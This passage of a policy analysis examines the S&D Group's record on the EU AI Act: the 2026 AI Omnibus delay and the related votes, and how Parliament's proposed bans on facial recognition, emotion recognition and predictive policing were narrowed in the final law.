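In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a "two-year clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and foundation models. They wanted time to prepare and wanted the rules simplified further. *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that more than 50 organisations responded by telling the Commission there was no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work.

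The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, when standards were late and several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. According to Niestadt, the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only once standards or other aids were available, with a final deadline for each type of system. It also proposed that providers relying on Article 6(3) should no longer have to register their systems. The duty to train staff in AI, another success the Group had claimed, would become a task for governments and the Commission.

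The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this would come from the change to staff training, and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay to the high-risk duties.

Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and restored a simpler form of registration. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The governments adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*, the approved text applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to systems on the law's list and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated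 products. The delays, of sixteen and twelve months respectively, are shorter than the two years the companies had requested.

The deal also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. AI in products under Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while for products under Section B the requirements take effect mainly through the rules for each sector.

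DIGITALEUROPE had asked for much more. In February 2026 it agreed that a delay was urgent, but its *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) warned that hurrying the law through would "freeze unresolved problems for years". Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices already had to prove their products safe under other laws, and the association wanted to remove the overlap. It proposed that lawmakers pass the delay quickly and discuss the remaining changes separately. In March, Bonefeld-Dahl asked for companies under Section A to move to Section B.

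EDRi, in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), urged Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement. It acknowledged that they had stopped the Commission from abolishing registration under Article 6(3), but said providers would have to disclose less, which would make wrong classifications harder to detect. EDRi argued that machinery law deals with physical safety and could miss other effects on workers, such as monitoring or a faster pace of work. It also objected to wider permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. More broadly, it worried that companies would learn to treat the period before a law applies as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

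Both organisations complained of a rushed process, although they wanted opposite results. EDRi's criticism of the evidence is strong, because the Commission reopened a major law without an impact assessment. Its case against any delay is weaker, because starting the duties in August 2026 without standards would have created the legal uncertainty that companies feared, and unprepared authorities probably could not have enforced the duties.

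### The Group's record on the Omnibus

On 22 October 2026 Parliament debated the global governance of AI. The S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, released the same day, opposed reopening the AI Act and claimed that in 2026 the Group had "opposed deregulation disguised as simplification in the AI Omnibus". Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Group, rejected self-regulation and argued that any technology on the European market should be safe.

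Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, had been one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Omnibus. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Kokalari accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" because they demanded more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones.

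That autumn, Benifei's argument focused on people harmed by AI rather than on innovation. In an interview cited by Soares, he said that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. The Commission had withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages, and Benifei said that people still struggled to prove fault and causation. The Group wanted the proposal back. This is a serious argument for better remedies, but it does not address Kokalari's complaint about European developers.

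Most of the Group's members supported the Omnibus as a whole. In the final vote, 114 voted in favour, including Agius Saliba, 4 voted against and 11 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Support was 88% in the Group, 76% among the Greens and 20% in The Left.

The March vote is harder to reconcile with the Group's claim. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists 101 S&D members in favour, including Agius Saliba, 2 against and 3 abstaining. Three French members who had voted in favour later recorded that they had meant to abstain. Benifei is not on any of the lists.

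That position went further than the final law in one important respect. *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN, says that amendment 44 moved every product law in Section A, including those on medical devices, to Section B. Most of the Group therefore voted for a package containing the change that DIGITALEUROPE wanted, but the final deal limited the change to machinery. Amendment 44 had no separate roll-call vote, so members may have accepted it as part of a compromise. The roll-call list gives each amendment's number but not the group that tabled it, so it doesn't show which changes the Group itself sought.

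The claim is easier to defend if it refers to particular parts of the Commission's proposal. The position the Group supported in March restored registration under Article 6(3) and, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, allowed the use of personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary. It also added a ban on apps that create sexual images of real people without their consent. By June, members had another reason to vote in favour, because without a new law the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August. Even so, Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the French Socialists largely abstained or voted against the deal.

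## The objections to the bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the banned practices. Parliament's version of June 2023 restricted police technology far more than the governments would accept, and the final version contains exceptions that digital rights groups considered dangerous. The groups mostly blamed the governments. In an early 2024 press release, *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, Reclaim Your Face also blamed "the Parliament's lead negotiators", who included Benifei. None of the main statements on the deal mentioned the S&D Group.

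### From Parliament's position to the final text

The table compares Parliament's amendments, available on EUR-Lex, with the adopted law. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has reproduced the law with the 2026 changes marked.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition: identifying people in a public place as a camera films them | Banned for everyone | Banned for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
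| Retrospective facial recognition: identifying people from recorded footage of public places | Banned, unless police had a judge's prior approval for a targeted search linked to a serious crime already committed | Legal but high-risk; police need approval for some searches |
| Emotion recognition: inferring feelings or intentions from faces, voices or other bodily data | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
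| Biometric categorisation: sorting people by traits inferred from bodily data | Banned for all sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapy with consent | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for sorting biometric data |
| Predictive policing: forecasting crimes or who will commit them | Banned if based on profiling, personality traits or past offences, for individuals and groups | Banned for individuals if based solely on profiling or personality traits |

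The police may use live facial recognition only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, such as murder, rape or environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

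Police may search only for a specific person, and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

The police must also notify the supervisory authorities of each use. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, objected that the law does not say when they must do so. In an analysis reported in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, he warned that supervisors might hear of a search only after it had ended.

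### What each side gave up

According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, Benifei told campaigners at the meeting before Parliament's vote that Parliament had to propose a very comprehensive ban because it knew the Council's position was so different. He wanted the ban to cover private operators and recorded footage, and promised to do his best to obtain "a complete ban in the Parliament". The June 2023 text largely achieved this, although it allowed some retrospective searches.

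The governments wanted much wider powers. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that the Council's position would have let police and border authorities use live recognition on people who refused to identify themselves. The position also excluded prisons and border control areas from the definition of public spaces.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) uses minutes of the ambassadors' meetings to show which member states asked for what. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool". On 24 November France asked to preserve searches for people who displayed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Five days later Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia criticised extending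 bans to law enforcement, and Greece wanted an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones.

The same day, 15 organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, asked the governments not to make the law "an enabler of mass and discriminatory surveillance", in a letter published by Amnesty International (2023). Denmark and Portugal, like Spain, had governments led by parties from the Group's political family at the time.

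Benifei also began to compromise before the deal. Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook's law enforcement section* described a counter-proposal from him and Tudorache that contained exceptions, including one for searches for specific victims. In November 2023, Biometric Update reported that negotiators were considering allowing some live recognition in exchange for bans on other practices.

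At the final trilogue, the Council presented the policing demands that Benifei opposed and García Pérez reportedly supported for a time. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators started discussing the bans at six in the morning. Henning published the Council's text, which makes it possible to compare the demands with the result:

- **Emotion recognition:** The final ban is almost identical to the Council's version, so Parliament lost the protection it had wanted in policing and at borders.
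- **Live recognition:** The Council listed 19 types of crime. The final list leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The deadline for requesting approval in an emergency fell from 48 to 24 hours, but an independent authority can now give approval, whereas the Council's text required a judge.
- **Retrospective recognition:** The Council wanted users only to notify the authorities. Parliament obtained an approval procedure.
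- **Biometric categorisation:** The Council wanted to allow sorting by race, religion or political opinion when these had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. The final law does not contain that exception.
- **Predictive policing:** The Council would have banned opening an investigation into someone solely because of a prediction. The final ban applies earlier, when a system assesses the person's risk of offending.

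Parliament therefore gave up more than the Council on emotion recognition and live recognition, but won several improvements on the Council's last offer. Bertuzzi reported that the French interior ministry was satisfied with the police exceptions. Austria approved the law but recorded its concerns about those exceptions.

### Whether the exceptions legalise live recognition

EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the day after the deal, criticised the EU for taking steps "to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* rejected Commissioner Thierry Breton's description of "a full ban…with only three exceptions" and called the result a "guidebook" for using the technology. Both were written before the final text was public. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (May 2024) added that no EU country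 had ever explicitly allowed the practice.

Before the AI Act, EU law restricted live recognition but did not ban it completely. Directive 2016/680, the data protection law for the police, allows officers to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, appropriate safeguards exist and, normally, EU or national law authorises it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most other organisations, prohibits such processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A government could therefore have tried to authorise live recognition by the police, and courts would have had to decide whether its law met the directive's conditions.

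The AI Act now limits such national laws to the three permitted purposes but does not replace them. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that the Act is not itself a legal basis for processing the data. Police cannot rely on the exceptions unless their country has passed a law allowing live recognition. The Commission also reminded governments in February 2024 that they could adopt stricter rules.

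Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that it was "not correct" to treat exceptions as permission, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Ekker's reading of the law is the better one. EDRi's warning is more convincing as a political prediction, because once EU law lists acceptable purposes, a government that wants the technology can use that list as a model.

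The Czech Republic provides some evidence for both views. Police there had used facial recognition at an airport since 2018 without a law explicitly allowing it, and the government later proposed one. Hynek Trojánek of the Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium objected that the proposal would let a court approve whole "predefined categories of persons" for the database. Recital 35 of the AI Act requires an "express and specific authorisation" for each live use. The Act may have encouraged the government to legalise the system, but it also gave opponents a rule to cite against the proposal.

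### How the limits on retrospective recognition changed

The December deal seemed to restrict searches of recorded footage to suspects in serious crimes, although EDRi pointed out that nobody had yet defined "serious". The text the Council had drafted by 22 December was weaker. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had been a shadow rapporteur, called it an "attack on civil rights" and said it let police search without a court's approval, according to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*.

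Reclaim Your Face complained that negotiators had removed the limit to serious cross-border crimes in supposedly technical talks, despite Spanish promises that nothing substantive would change. The coalition understood that France had led the effort before the Paris Olympics. It warned that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime could now justify a search. Amnesty International and its partners similarly said in a joint analysis, published on 3 April 2024 and based on the 6 March draft, that suspicion of any crime would be enough, a lower threshold than under existing data protection law.

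Under Article 26(10) of the adopted law, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), Hahn's criticism holds for first identifications but not for every search. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request approval from a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if objective, verifiable facts link that person to the offence.

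The article sets no minimum level of seriousness, so the campaigners were also right that a minor crime can qualify. A genuine present or foreseeable threat of a crime can also provide the necessary link. "Vague" is too strong a word for that condition, though police will have considerable room to decide what is foreseeable.

The joint analysis was wrong about the lower threshold. Article 26(10) leaves Directive 2016/680 in force, and police must comply with both. According to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*, the EU's Court of Justice has since held that reasonable suspicion alone does not make collecting someone's biometric data strictly necessary. The police must consider the seriousness of the offence and give reasons in each case.

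The AI Omnibus also delays the new safeguards for biometrics and law enforcement until December 2027, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Until then, people must rely mostly on existing data protection and national law.

### National security, borders and the non-public register

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission had proposed excluding only military systems. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to Maggiore and colleagues. A source on Parliament's side told them that this was one of the toughest battles and that "we lost it".

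Amnesty International and its partners warned that governments could invoke national security to introduce mass surveillance without any of the law's safeguards. The national security exemption also covers private companies. Maggiore and colleagues went further and wrote that police with national security concerns could freely target climate demonstrations. This is doubtful because the exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for national security, so ordinary policing and public security remain within the law even if officers describe a protest as a threat. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission also wants the law's exclusions to be interpreted narrowly. However, a government may still label a system as national security, and outsiders may have no practical way to check.

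The final law follows the Council in excluding border control areas from the definition of public spaces, so the ban on live recognition does not apply there. The joint analysis said that none of the bans "meaningfully apply to the migration context". This is a fair description of the bans on live and emotion recognition, but less fair of the ban on biometric categorisation, which also applies to border authorities. The organisations mistakenly described that ban as limited to workplaces and education.

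They also objected that the list of high-risk systems leaves out fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration, and that large EU migration databases need not comply until 2030. At Breyer's meeting, Birgit Sippel, the Group's coordinator on civil liberties, had opposed the special treatment of these databases. On other migration issues, the campaigners thought Parliament itself had asked for too little. Access Now noted that Parliament had been reluctant to ban the most dangerous border systems, so some protections were missing before the trilogues began.

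In the EU database of high-risk systems, entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control contain less information and go into a section that the public cannot see. It is harder to justify hiding the fact that an agency uses a certain kind of system at all than to justify secrecy about a current investigation, especially since journalists and the people affected may need this information to bring a complaint.

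### How the rules apply in practice

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans. They help with several disputed cases, although the law firm Freshfields points out that they do not bind the courts.

If a camera records a protester throwing a stone, the police could, once Article 26(10) applies, use facial recognition to identify the thrower without approval, because the recording links that person to the offence. They would need approval to look for the identified suspect in other footage. They could not identify everyone present just to learn who attended. However, the law bans searches made "in an untargeted way, without any link" to a crime or threat, and police might argue that one stone links the whole crowd to a crime. Parliament's text would have prevented even the search for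 the thrower, because it allowed only searches linked to serious crimes such as terrorism or human trafficking.

A border guard may use software intended to detect whether a traveller is lying, provided that national law allows it and the system meets the high-risk requirements once these apply. The guard's employer may not use the same software to monitor the guard's mood, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work. Supporters of the final text have not explained why a traveller questioned by the state needs less protection than an employee. Access Now also feared that employers and schools would use the ban's safety exception to install biased "aggression detection" systems. The guidelines limit the exception to protecting life and health, so it does not cover theft prevention.

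The guidelines exclude software that forecasts burglaries by district from the ban because it does not assess individuals. EDRi was therefore right that the ban misses many predictive policing systems, although Parliament's version might also have missed some that used only statistics about places. A score that uses someone's nationality, address and debts to predict whether they will commit a crime is illegal. But software may support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because the ban applies to predictions based "solely" on profiling, a police force could add other evidence to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applies.

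The AI Act's ban on live recognition does not apply to a supermarket that scans customers' faces to find known shoplifters, unless the supermarket acts on behalf of the police. The supermarket must still comply with the GDPR, and entering a shop does not count as explicit consent. Parliament would have banned the system outright because its proposed ban covered every user and its definition of public spaces included privately owned places.

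In March 2025 Hungary made it possible to ban events such as Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendance was punishable by a fine. The AI Act forbids the police to identify people live for this offence, because it is not one of the 16 types of crime for which the Act allows live identification and does not carry a four-year sentence.

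The Hungarian authorities could argue that they compare the images later. The legal definition of live recognition includes short delays, to prevent circumvention, and the guidelines treat a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place. The ban would therefore cover identifying marchers while they are still in the street, but probably not checking footage the next day. Until December 2027, the main EU obstacle to such a search is the requirement of strict necessity in police data protection law, and a search to fine someone for attending a peaceful march would be hard to justify under it. Article 26(10) will then require a link to a criminal offence or a similar ground, and a court may have to decide whether Hungary's minor offence counts.

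Authorities could enforce the bans from August 2025, but six months later Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action and noted that responsibility was scattered among many national bodies.

### "Without making any concessions"

For all five practices, the final law allows something that Parliament had voted to ban. This contradicts Benifei's claim, in the S&D Group's March 2024 statement, that the Group had defended fundamental rights without concessions. Benifei himself stopped insisting on the complete ban before the end and helped to draft exceptions to it.

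Benifei also described one of the bans too broadly when he said that an AI system would "not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime". The law prohibits this only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. His claim about emotion recognition in workplaces and education was accurate apart from the medical and safety exceptions. His claim that systems could no longer deduce people's ethnic, religious or political affiliation was also close to the text, but the exception to that ban is unclear. Reclaim Your Face feared that police could sort people in camera footage by skin colour, while the law's explanation gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour.

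The Group has a better defence when it compares the final law with the Commission's 2021 proposal. The law at least partly bans emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, predictive policing and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras, none of which the proposal banned. The proposal would also have allowed live biometric searches for suspects in 32 types of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final law halves the list and raises the threshold to four years, but it also extends the exception for victims to all missing people.

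Even EDRi acknowledged that the conditions for live recognition were narrower than the governments had wanted and that Parliament had "fought hard to limit the damage". The credit belongs to Parliament as a whole, but Benifei can claim a share because he opposed the Council's demands when the president of his group reportedly did not.
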